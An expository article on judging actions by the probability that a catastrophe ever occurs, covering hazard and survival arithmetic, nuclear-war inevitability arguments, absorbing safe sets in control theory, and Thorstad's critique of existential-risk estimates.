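# Judging actions by the probability that an outcome ever occurs

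## Measuring an action by whether an outcome ever occurs

The eventual probability of an outcome is the probability that it ever occurs, with no deadline. People who study rare and severe events often judge an action, such as a treaty, a research programme or an insurer's pricing rule, by how much it lowers the eventual probability of a bad outcome. This measure suits irreversible outcomes, such as human extinction, and doesn't require the analyst to choose a cut-off date. But it can give odd results over long horizons, and philosophers, actuaries, epidemiologists and conservation biologists have developed measures that avoid some of these problems.

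Very different fields use measures of this kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, as stated in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe (human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked 1,321 AI researchers how probable it was that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, without specifying a date. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience at Harvard an adapted version of the question. In insurance mathematics, *Hybrid Risk Processes* (2025) describes the probability that a company's surplus ever falls below zero as the classical and most fundamental definition of insolvency. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989),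 in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, made the old claim that nuclear war is inevitable precise by working out the conditions under which the probability that it ever occurs equals one.

### From the risk in one period to the probability of "ever"

Let T be the time at which the outcome first occurs, counted in years, centuries or any other convenient period, with T = ∞ if it never occurs. The table lists four quantities that describe T and illustrates each with a boiler that has a 20% risk of bursting in its first year and, if it survives, a 10% risk in its second. The owner scraps it after two years.

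| Quantity | Meaning | How to compute it | The boiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period risk, or hazard, hₙ | Probability that the outcome occurs in period n, given that it has not occurred before | 1 − S(n)/S(n − 1), with S(0) = 1 | 20%, then 10% |
| Survival probability S(n) | Probability that the outcome has not occurred by the end of period n | (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ) | 80%, then 72% |
| Cumulative risk C(n) | Probability that the outcome occurs at least once in the first n periods | 1 − S(n) | 20%, then 28% |
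| Eventual probability E | Probability that T is finite | The limit of C(n) as n grows without end | 28% |

The second year has a period risk of 10% but adds only eight percentage points to the cumulative risk. Of a hundred such boilers, 20 burst in the first year, and a tenth of the remaining 80, or eight, burst in the second.

When the period risk is the same number r in every period, the cumulative risk over N periods is 1 − (1 − r)^N (Thorstad 2023, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*). For small risks over short spans, this is close to N times r, so people tend to add up the risks from each period. At 1% a year, adding gives 10% over ten years, which is close to the correct 9.6%, but it gives 100% over a hundred years, which is far above the correct 63%.

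Cumulative risk never falls as the deadline moves later, and it can't exceed one. So the limit in the last row always exists, and the eventual probability is at least as large as the cumulative risk at any deadline. The research group AI Impacts relies on this in its *FAQ* when it explains the survey of AI researchers, saying that a 5% chance of extinction within 100 years presumably means at least a 5% chance for all time. But if the eventual probability is 5%, the risk over the next hundred years could be almost anything from practically zero to 5%.

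An eventual probability is easy to confuse with a cumulative risk by a deadline, because people quote both in the same units and often under the same name. *The problem with P(doom)*, a column by the economist Tim Harford (2026), gives two examples involving "P(doom)", the popular label for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought a P(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable", and Harford reports no date for it. Hubinger's figure is a cumulative risk over ten years, so his eventual probability must be at least that high. Hinton's, taken literally, is an eventual probability, and someone could hold it while thinking the next decade nearly safe.

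Actuaries use the same kinds of quantities under other names. *Building Resilience in Wireless Communication Systems With a Secret-Key Budget* (2024), which applies insurers' ruin theory to an engineering problem, presents the probability of ruin before time t, the survival probability, and the probability of "ultimate ruin", meaning that the time of ruin is finite. *Insurance risk models in a heterogeneous time-dependent population* (2026) expresses the probability of ultimate ruin as the probability that the lowest level the surplus ever reaches is below zero.

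By definition, T records only the first occurrence, which is a limitation for outcomes that can happen more than once. Nothing is lost for extinction, since it is an absorbing state, a state with no way out. But there could be a second nuclear war, and the eventual probability doesn't distinguish a future with one nuclear war from a future with five.

### The change an action makes

Scoring an action takes something to compare it with. The baseline is that course of events, usually what would happen without the action. For an action a and a baseline b, the eventual-probability measure is

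ΔE(a) = P(T < ∞ | a) − P(T < ∞ | b),

the eventual probability with the action minus the eventual probability under the baseline. If the outcome is a catastrophe, a good action has a negative score. *Beyond Existential Risk* works with the probability of avoiding catastrophe instead, which flips the sign and leaves the size alone. Its baseline is an action that wastes the time or money at the agent's disposal.

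Other baselines are possible. A donor who compares a grant with burning the money will give it a higher score than one who compares it with the next-best grant. Changing the baseline shifts every action's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how the actions rank. It does affect how much credit an action gets and whether it counts as helping at all.

Confusion about the size of a change is more common. A fall in risk from 10% to 8% is two percentage points in absolute terms and a fifth in relative terms. "A 20% reduction" could therefore mean a relative fall from 10% to 8% or, in Thorstad's other example, an absolute fall from 30% to 10%. The absolute change is the relative change multiplied by the starting risk.

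Often the only way to tell whether an author means percentage points or a fraction of the existing risk is to redo the calculation. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians working on AI safety can reduce the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. There are a little over eight billion people, so he must mean a tenth of a percentage point. If he had meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the expected number would have been a little over 800,000.

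Thorstad takes an estimate from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that a biosecurity programme costing 250 billion dollars would cut biological risk by 1% in relative terms. At the top of their range of starting figures, 0.02 biological catastrophes per century, that is a cut of 0.02 percentage points per century, a fifth of Gowers's "0.1%". This comparison leaves aside what time span Gowers has in mind.

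Expected-value calculations should use absolute changes in probability, because these calculations multiply a probability by the value of what is at stake. Absolute changes are also the same size whether we measure risk or survival. When risk falls from 10% to 8%, survival rises from 90% to 92%, so both change by two percentage points. In relative terms, risk falls by 20% and survival rises by about 2.2%.

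But an absolute change still needs a time span, and leaving it out can make a very ambitious goal look modest. Bostrom once estimated that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives, assuming that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years. The multiplication is right (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸), but as Thorstad points out, the estimate holds only if the reduction is in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. The same reduction in this century's risk alone would be worth far fewer lives, because humanity would still have to survive the later centuries for those future lives to come about.

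### Why "whether" seems to outweigh "when"

The best-known argument for asking whether an outcome ever occurs, despite these complications, comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with an apparent case for hurrying. A technologically advanced civilisation could spread through the local supercluster of galaxies and sustain an enormous population there. Even on his most conservative estimate, each second of delay in starting loses more than ten trillion potential lives. On a utilitarian view that counts those lives, almost nothing seems more urgent than faster technological progress.

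Bostrom then argues that reducing existential risk matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny share of the total potential value, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose all or nearly all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

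The arithmetic behind a figure of that size is short. Suppose the good future would last L years, each as valuable as the next. Starting d years late loses the fraction d/L of it. Raising the probability of getting it by p gains, in expectation, the fraction p. The two balance when d = pL, and with L at a billion years and p at 0.01 that is 10 million years. (This treats the good future as nearly certain otherwise. If it is less than certain, a delay costs less in expectation, and the balance tips further towards safety.)

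The same reasoning applies beyond space settlement, wherever the outcome is irreversible, its aftermath is vast compared with any change in its date, and a distant year counts for about as much as a near one. Bostrom allows that the conclusion would still hold if the future were discounted slightly.

He also gives a case where this approach fails. Someone who cares only about people who already exist, and who thinks some of them might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, has to weigh speed against safety, because people now alive will die of old age while they wait. For that person, when the outcome occurs is comparable in importance to whether it occurs.

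For anyone who accepts its premises, the argument shows that a one-percentage-point increase in the probability that the outcome ever occurs is very valuable. It does not show how much a given action can raise that probability, and the increase may be less than one percentage point.

### Certainty, dilution and timing

If the outcome has an eventual probability of one under every available action, ΔE is zero for all of them, and a reckless policy scores the same as a careful one. Even a small risk in each period can make the outcome certain eventually if the risk never goes away.

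Dilution is less absolute and probably more common. An action usually affects only some dangers, for a limited time. Background risk is the risk from everything the action does not affect, including later dangers. In some of the futures where the action prevents a catastrophe this century, one happens later anyway, so the action reduces the probability that a catastrophe ever occurs by less than it reduces this century's risk, and sometimes by much less.

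The measure also ignores when an outcome occurs. Suppose two policies each leave a 60% probability that a catastrophe eventually occurs. Under the first policy, any catastrophe would come within ten years, and under the second, only after a million years. The measure gives both policies the same score, although nearly anyone would strongly prefer the second.

How useful this measure is in practice for comparing actions depends on how the period risk changes in the far future. If the risk falls quickly enough and stays low, the probability that the outcome ever occurs remains below one, and an action taken now can keep most of its effect. If the risk doesn't fall, the measure may be close to useless.

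To distinguish the quantities, suppose that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening in each century if it has not already happened. An action would halve this risk for the present century only. The baseline is the same world without the action.

The 10% is a round number and not especially pessimistic for the field. Thorstad cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16.6% for existential risk this century, and a median estimate of 19% among attendees of a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The halving is a much more generous assumption than the 10%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that spending 250 billion dollars would reduce biological risk alone by one hundredth.

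The action reduces the risk of catastrophe this century from 10% to 5%, a fall of five percentage points, or one half in relative terms. The probability of reaching the end of the century without catastrophe therefore rises from 90% to 95%. In each later century, the people who get that far face a 10% risk, the same as without the action.

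## When the probability that something ever happens reaches one

If the 10% risk per century never goes away, the catastrophe in the standing example is certain to happen eventually, and halving the risk for the present century doesn't make it any less certain. This follows from a formula for the eventual probability. To avoid the outcome for ever, the world has to get through every period, so

E = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…,

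where the product runs over all periods. The periods needn't be independent of each other, because each hₙ is already conditional on survival up to that point.

If any period has a risk of one, E equals one. Otherwise, E equals one exactly when the period risks add up to infinity.

An infinite sum makes the outcome certain because 1 − h is never more than e^(−h). The probability of surviving n periods is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the first n risks, which goes to zero as the sum grows without bound. If the sum is finite, there is some date after which the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe after that date can't exceed the sum of those risks, so a world that reaches the date has a better than even chance of lasting for ever. The world also has some chance of reaching the date, because there are finitely many periods before it, each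 with a risk below one, so the catastrophe is not certain.

The continuous-time version replaces the sum with an integral. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the probability of surviving to time t as e raised to minus the hazard accumulated up to t. Its account of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, also lists a survival probability that tends to zero as a basic property. That is reasonable for patients and light bulbs, but for nuclear war or extinction it assumes the answer by setting E to one.

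An infinite sum stays infinite if finitely many of its terms change. In the running example, the probability of surviving N centuries is 0.9^N without the action and 0.95 × 0.9^(N−1) with it. The action makes survival to any later date about 5.6% more likely in relative terms, but both probabilities approach zero as N grows, so in the limit ΔE = 1 − 1 = 0.

An action that doubled this century's risk would also score zero, and so would one that caused the catastrophe tomorrow. Even an action that permanently halved the risk to 5% per century would score zero, because the risks across all centuries would still add up to infinity.

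### How fast the risk has to fall

An outcome can be certain to happen eventually even if the risk per period falls towards zero. Suppose the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The probability of surviving n periods is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which cancels to 1/(n + 1). This goes to zero as n grows, so the outcome is certain. If the risks are instead the squares of these, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they add up to about 0.64 and the eventual probability is exactly one half.

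Avenhaus and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear war. In their model, the yearly probability of war starts at some value and shrinks by some factor each year. If the factor is constant, the probability that war ever occurs is below one, whatever the starting value. That probability is one if the yearly probability never shrinks, or if the percentage by which it shrinks each year declines at a constant rate.

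The fading reduction is the least obvious case. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by 20% in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third, and so on. The cuts never stop, but they shrink so quickly that the risk levels off at about 0.65% a year. From then on the risk is practically constant, so the sum of the yearly risks over an endless future is infinite.

The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes an example from Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb, in which the yearly risk falls by a constant factor. If the probability of a nuclear war is 1% this year, and each year's probability is 80% of the previous year's, the probability that one ever happens is about 5%. The yearly risks of 1%, 0.8%, 0.64% and so on add up to 1%/(1 − 0.8) = 5%, which slightly overstates the true probability of 4.9%.

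The result is sensitive to how much the risk falls each year:

| Yearly fall in the risk, starting from 1% | Sum of all the yearly risks | Eventual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Garwin's example) | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| None | Infinite | 100% |

Avenhaus and colleagues stress the importance of the reduction factor, and the table shows why. Doubling Garwin's starting risk to 2% would raise the eventual probability to 9.6%, about the same effect as halving the yearly fall from 20% to 10%. The difference between an eventual probability of one and a probability below one can also matter little. If the risk falls by a thousandth each year, the eventual probability is 99.996%, which few people would find reassuring.

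### Is nuclear war inevitable?

Towards the end of the Cold War, the cryptographer Martin Hellman argued in *Nuclear War* that nuclear war was inevitable, at least on the course the world was then following. He compares nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette. With a six-chambered revolver, the player has a one-in-six chance of dying at each pull of the trigger. With a 600-chambered revolver, he can expect to live a hundred times as long, but if he plays every day he will still eventually die.

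Hellman treats every small war that draws in the superpowers, every stray missile and every false alert as a pull of the trigger. He counts 3,703 low-level false alerts in the United States in 1979 and the first half of 1980. He concludes that cutting the world's arsenals from 50,000 weapons to 25,000 would not make nuclear war any less inevitable. Nor would eliminating them, since people would still know how to build new ones and would be under great pressure to do so in a war.

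The argument is valid if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero. Halving the risk once would still leave it above such a level, so Hellman is right that this would only delay the war. Halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero, an argument The Strategist attributes to advocates of abolition, but if the risk started at 1%, the probability that a nuclear war ever happens would be about 2%.

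Garwin and Hellman therefore agree about the mathematics but make different assumptions about whether the risk can keep falling. Garwin's assumption is very demanding if taken literally. After 50 years of his reductions, the risk would be about one in seven million a year. After 62 years it would be below one in a hundred million, which is roughly the yearly chance Hellman elsewhere gives for an extinction-level asteroid impact. It is hard to believe any arrangement among nuclear powers could be that safe.

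For most practical purposes, the reductions don't have to continue forever. Nearly 99% of the total risk in Garwin's example falls in the first 20 years. If the reductions stopped after 50 years and the risk stayed at one in seven million a year, the eventual probability would jump from 4.9% to 100%, but the remaining risk would take about 70,000 years to add one percentage point. For anyone concerned with the next few thousand years, the two futures are nearly identical.

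People also use the word "inevitable" for finite periods, where the numbers have to be checked. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow concluded in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". Hellman wrote that the small daily risks make it virtually inevitable over a century. His later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts the risk on the order of 1% a year. At exactly 1%, the probability over a century is 63%, which is terrible but not virtually inevitable. Reaching 95% would take a risk of about 3% a year. The Strategist also overstates a cumulative probability, giving 99% after 8,000 years for a 1% chance every 40 years, when the correct figure is 87%.

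The article's main objection to the inevitability argument is that it treats years as independent, like coin tosses, when what happens in one year changes the odds in the next. According to the article, the probability of nuclear war was lower in 1963 because it had been higher in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. This gives a reason to doubt that the yearly risk is constant, since people can learn from a near miss, but it doesn't affect the product formula, which allows for such dependence. Dependence could also raise the risk, for instance if decades without a war made governments careless.

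Hellman's later chapter defends the constant rate. He estimates that the worst month of the missile crisis probably held more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years after 1955, so he knows that the risk has varied greatly. Since nobody can predict when the next such month will come, he uses the same average for every future year. This seems reasonable for his purpose, which includes working out the odds for a child born today with a life expectancy of 85 years. It is a much weaker basis for claims about "ever", because dangerous years may become rarer even if nobody can predict when they will come, and over an unlimited future the answer depends on whether they do. Hellman avoids this problem in the chapter by saying that he will never write "the probability of a nuclear war" without specifying a time period, because the phrase makes no sense without one.

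*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* states that even a very low annual likelihood makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years, provided the likelihood is "nondecreasing." The dispute depends on whether that condition holds.

### States that a system never leaves

Engineers who design controllers for robots and vehicles have studied the closely related question of whether a system that moves from state to state under random disturbances can stay within a set of safe states forever.

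Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, answer this using absorbing sets. A set of states is absorbing if a system in it stays in it with probability one, though the system may keep moving between states in the set. Extinction is an absorbing state outside the safe region. If the safe region contains no absorbing set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting point.

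The theorem requires the safe region to be compact, which in ordinary space means that it is bounded and includes its own edges, and the system's random behaviour to vary continuously with its state. If there is no absorbing set, then over some fixed number of steps the risk of leaving the safe region is at least some fixed positive amount from every state. If that minimum is 1% over 20 years, the chance of surviving k such periods is at most 0.99^k, which goes to zero as k grows. The system therefore eventually leaves the safe region with probability one, like Hellman's player with the large revolver, who is eventually shot.

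Garwin's example fits this rule, even though the world has a 95% chance of lasting for ever without its yearly risk ever reaching zero. If the yearly risk is the state of the system, the states 1%, 0.8%, 0.64% and so on approach zero, so a region that contains them and includes its own edges must also include zero. A world with zero risk stays safe for ever, so the state "zero risk" is an absorbing set. The world in Garwin's example never reaches that state, but it approaches quickly enough for lasting survival to be possible. In general, a system needs a permanently safe set that it can enter or approach.

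The safe region also has to be bounded for the theorem to apply. In *On Certificates for Almost Sure Reachability in Stochastic Systems*, Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) study when a system is certain to reach a given target, which can be thought of as the danger zone. A number that moves up or down at random by at most one each step will eventually come close to zero, wherever it starts. An unstable linear system, which tends to multiply its distance from the origin, is not certain to reach any bounded target. By analogy, a margin of safety that only fluctuates will eventually run out, while one that keeps growing in proportion to its size might last forever, even without an absorbing set.

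The result also holds when someone is controlling the system. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) shows that if the safe region contains no such "attractor", the system leaves the region with probability one, whatever policy the controller follows. ΔE is then zero for any two policies.

An absorbing set must withstand every possible disturbance, however rare. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, consider systems whose disturbances have a known maximum range but unknown probabilities. They prove that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a set that no disturbance in the range can push the system out of. To certify safety, they first look for such a set using only the range of the disturbances,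 because a finite sample cannot rule out a rare shock later on. They then use a finite sample of disturbances to estimate the chance of reaching the set in a limited time.

If the disturbances have no maximum size, there may be no such set. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) gives the example of noise that follows a bell curve and adds directly to the state of the system. Sooner or later a shock will be large enough to push the system out of any bounded region, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

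Tkachev and Abate also show that a tiny change to a model can reduce the probability of staying safe for ever from one to zero. In their example, a system is certain to stay safe if it starts in some of its states. Adding a tiny chance δ, at every step, of a random jump that might land it outside the safe region reduces the probability of staying safe for ever to zero from every starting state. When δ is small, the two models are almost indistinguishable over any single step, and if it is small enough, no measurement of present-day risk could tell them apart. The eventual probability is therefore very hard to estimate, because it can depend entirely on a difference that nobody can observe.

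For a civilisation, an absorbing safe set would be a condition in which no possible event could cause an existential catastrophe or remove the protection against one. A treaty that prevented all wars while it lasted would not qualify if some future government could withdraw from it. Permanence alone is not enough either, since an unrecoverable dystopia is also permanent, which is why it counts as an existential catastrophe and lies outside the safe set.

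The closest idea in the literature on existential risk is what Toby Ord calls existential security. According to *What is existential security*, a summary of the idea as it appears in Ord's book *The Precipice*, he describes it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Ord doesn't ask for zero risk, which he regards as an impossible target. He asks for a risk that keeps falling. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. (These are the figures in the second row of the table above, with centuries in place of years.)

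Ord gives some reasons to think that such a decline is possible without constantly increasing effort. Better institutions and a better understanding of the risks would protect many later centuries as well as the present one. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, so new ones would eventually stop appearing.

The summary also points out that the total can stay low if the future has an end date. If the death of the last stars ends everything in a trillion years anyway, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1%. An end date makes "ever" a finite period, so the risks can't sum to infinity. Without an end date, even a very low constant risk makes the eventual probability one. The "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, is therefore not strictly enough to keep that probability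 below one.

### Not knowing the rate

All of these calculations treat the risk in each period as known. Suppose instead that the risk is the same in every period but unknown, and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the risk is r, the probability of surviving n periods is (1 − r)^n. Averaging this over all values of r gives 1/(n + 1).

This is the survival probability for the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, because someone who doesn't know r would assign those risks to successive periods. The risk is 1/2 in the first period. If the world survives, a high r becomes less plausible, and the risk for the second period falls to 1/3. The estimate falls because survival is evidence that the true risk, which hasn't changed, was low all along.

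The outcome is still certain to happen, since 1/(n + 1) goes to zero. But the expected waiting time is infinite, even though there is an even chance that the outcome occurs in the first period. The expected wait equals the sum of the survival probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. It is infinite because of the rare cases in which r is very small and the wait is very long.

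This kind of uncertainty makes a large difference to the best-known estimate of a constant extinction rate. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, discounted the future by 0.1% a year to allow for the possibility of human extinction. If that rate holds indefinitely, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving another century, but a 99.3% chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work that presents these figures, calls the first plausible and the other two far too pessimistic. It argues that a constant rate would be appropriate only "if we were sure that there was a fixed rate of extinction per year".

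One can quantify this objection with a distribution that *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) attributes to Sozou, who used it to explain why people and animals discount delayed rewards as they do. Sozou assumed that the hazard rate is unknown and follows an exponential distribution, so that low rates are more likely than high ones. If the average rate is k, the probability of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). With k at the Stern Review's 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is one in eleven, about 2,000 times as high as with a rate known to be 0.1%. Over 200 years, the chance is 83% with the unknown rate and 82% with the known one. Assuming a known rate is therefore fairly harmless in an analysis of the next 200 years, but very misleading in one that extends to 10,000 years.

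The same effect appears with just two candidate rates. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's figure is too high by at least a factor of ten. If annual rates of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, and nearly all of it comes from the lower rate. Over 100,000 years, the chance falls to about one in 44,000. Uncertainty between two positive rates makes long survival much more likely, but extinction is still certain eventually.

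The eventual probability can be below one only if we give some credence to a future whose risks have a finite sum. The simplest such future has zero risk. If someone gives it a credence of z and otherwise expects a constant positive risk, the eventual probability is 1 − z. Giving credence to ever smaller positive rates is not enough. The uniform distribution includes rates arbitrarily close to zero, but it gives zero itself no weight, so the eventual probability is still one.

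*Extinction risk and longtermism* offers several reasons to give lasting safety some weight. Some dangers are "transition risks", which a civilisation faces only once. The paper's main example is artificial superintelligence, which might kill everyone when it first appears but might pose little further risk if it doesn't. It might also be impossible to build, in which case it never posed any danger. Treating a transition risk as a constant yearly rate counts it repeatedly. A benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all its competitors might even neutralise the other dangers, and the paper suggests that space settlement might do so too. The paper puts the probability that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at five or ten percent.

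Transition risks keep the probability of eventual catastrophe below one only if there are finitely many of them, or if later ones are much less dangerous than earlier ones. An endless supply of new technologies, each with a 1% chance of ending civilisation, would make catastrophe as certain as a constant yearly risk would.

The five or ten percent is also a guess. When a reader asked why it shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, the critique's author replied that it was a subjective judgement and that 0.5% seemed too low. Such a guess may be the best anyone can do, but it has an unusual amount of influence here because, whatever the risk is over the next few thousand years, the probability of lasting for ever can't be higher than the probability that the far future is safe.

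In the standing example, suppose there is a 5% to 10% chance that the risk disappears for good after the present century, and that otherwise it stays at 10% per century forever. The action saves the long-term future only if the risk disappears, so it lowers the eventual probability of catastrophe by 5% to 10% of five percentage points, or 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points.

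## Why a single action barely moves the long-run probability

The product formula for survival shows how much later dangers dilute the effect of an action.

Suppose that an action lowers the risk in one period by an absolute amount δ and leaves the risk in every other period unchanged. The action raises that period's factor in the product, 1 − h, by δ, so

ΔS(N) = δ × (probability of surviving the other N − 1 periods).

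In the running example, δ is five percentage points and each of the other centuries has a 10% risk. Over 100 centuries, the action raises the probability of survival by 0.05 × 0.9⁹⁹, or about 1.5 in a million. If all risk ended after five centuries, only four other centuries would be dangerous, and the same action would raise the probability of surviving forever by 0.05 × 0.9⁴, or about 3.3 percentage points, which is more than 20,000 times as much.

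The table gives the rise in the probability of survival, in percentage points, for an action that lowers this century's risk by five points.

| Risk in each later century | Over 5 centuries | Over 100 centuries | Over 10,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.00015 | Practically zero |
| 1% | 4.8 | 1.8 | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

As a rule of thumb, the sum of the later risks determines how much of an action's effect remains. If they sum to 0.1, about 90% of the effect remains. If they sum to 1, a little over a third remains, and if they sum to 10, about one part in 22,000 remains.

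The gain is the same whichcentury the action protects. Halving the risk in the fiftieth century would also raise the chance of surviving 100 centuries by 1.5 in a million. Halving the risk in all 100 centuries would raise that chance from 0.003% to 0.6%, about 4,000 times the gain from protecting a single century.

Dilution also leaves the ranking of many actions unchanged. If two actions affect only this century's risk, later dangers shrink both effects by the same factor, so the better action still ranks higher. The ranking can change when one action does good that doesn't depend on distant survival, such as preventing malaria by handing out bed nets.

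### What a tiny reduction over a billion years requires

Thorstad uses this dilution to argue that many estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are far too high. He attributes the overestimates to three mistakes: working with cumulative risk when people can only change the risk in nearby periods, ignoring background risk, and assuming that the future population will be about as large as its environment can support.

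His main example of the first mistake is Bostrom's hundred-million-life estimate, which requires a cut of one-millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) in the cumulative risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. If an action lowers the cumulative risk by 10⁻⁸, the world must have at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long once someone has taken the action. With a constant risk of r per century, this means that

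(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10⁻⁸,

so r can be at most about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, a slip that doesn't affect his argument.) The estimates of present risk that he cites are mostly between 15% and 20% per century, roughly 100,000 times higher. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, a blog version of the argument, concludes that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false but is "badly misleading", because it makes an enormous fall in risk per century sound tiny.

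Under the dilution formula, an action that lowered only this century's risk, by five percentage points, would achieve Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ if the risk in later centuries averaged about 1.5 in a million. This argument conflates the need for later risk to be extraordinarily low with a need for the action to make it low.

Thorstad doubts that people alive today could make the long-run risk low. They may reduce the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but he thinks they have little influence over the risk a thousand or a million centuries from now. Later generations would have to keep it low, and a few careless ones could undo the others' efforts. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

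Thorstad expects this cooperation between generations to be hard to achieve. Each generation would bear the full burden of its precautions but only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe, since most of that loss would fall on people not yet born. People are impatient and only moderately altruistic, and no generation can punish a later one for breaking the agreement. Ord praises this part of Thorstad's paper in comments on its forum post. Ord himself proposes a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to a shrinking share of a finite "risk budget".

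But Ord does not think Bostrom made a mistake. He agrees that surviving for a billion years requires an average extinction risk of roughly one in a billion per year, but points out that the nautilus family has lasted about 500 million years, so risks about that low do occur in nature. Bostrom's calculation requires only a small chance, such as one in a million, that humanity's risk will fall that low.

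A rough calculation supports Bostrom's figure of 10⁻⁸. A risk of one in a billion per year gives a 37% chance of lasting a billion years. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the risk falls to that level after this century. An action that lowers this century's risk by five percentage points then adds 0.05 × 0.000001 × 0.37, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, to the probability of lasting a billion years, which is slightly more than Bostrom's figure. For an action a hundredth as powerful to add 10⁻⁸, the chance that the risk falls that low would have to be about one in 18,000, which is still modest.

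The nautilus is weaker evidence than it looks because Ord picked it for having survived. If the risk of extinction were ten times his figure, about one family in 150 would still last 500 million years, and there have been many families. But his argument doesn't depend only on the nautilus. Anyone who thinks lasting safety has even a one-in-a-million chance can accept Bostrom's arithmetic.

### Background risk and the price of biosecurity

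Thorstad's second mistake is easiest to see in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's case for their biosecurity programme. They calculated the cost per year of life saved as

C / (N × L × R),

where C is the cost ($250 billion), N is the number of biological catastrophes expected per century, L is the number of life-years that one would destroy, and R is the relative cut in risk (1%). For L they took ten billion people living for another million years, or 10¹⁶ life-years. They estimated N by three methods, with very different results.

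The choice of L means that if a biological catastrophe doesn't kill everyone, nothing else will for a million years. Thorstad replaces L with an expected number of life-years, weighting each century by the chance of surviving it. He then recalculates the cost with a 20% risk per century from all sources, both for a programme that lowers biological risk permanently and for one that lowers it only this century.

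| Method | Biological catastrophes per century | Original cost per life-year | Permanent cut, 20% total risk | Cut this century only, 20% total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| Model 2 | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Model 3 | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

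(Thorstad's paper has $5.00 as the upper end of Model 1's original estimate, but the formula gives $0.50.)

The figures in the last column are about 2,000 times the original ones. At a constant risk of 20% per century, preventing a catastrophe now gives humanity an average of five centuries, counting the present one, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed 10,000.

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. The original estimates are well below that under Models 1 and 3. With a total risk of 20%, a permanent cut costs less than $100 only at the favourable end of Model 1, and a cut for this century alone costs more than $100 throughout the table. The costs rise much less if the total risk is 1% per century. A permanent cut then costs about the same as in the original estimates, while a cut for this century alone costs $1,800 to $5,000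 under Model 3.

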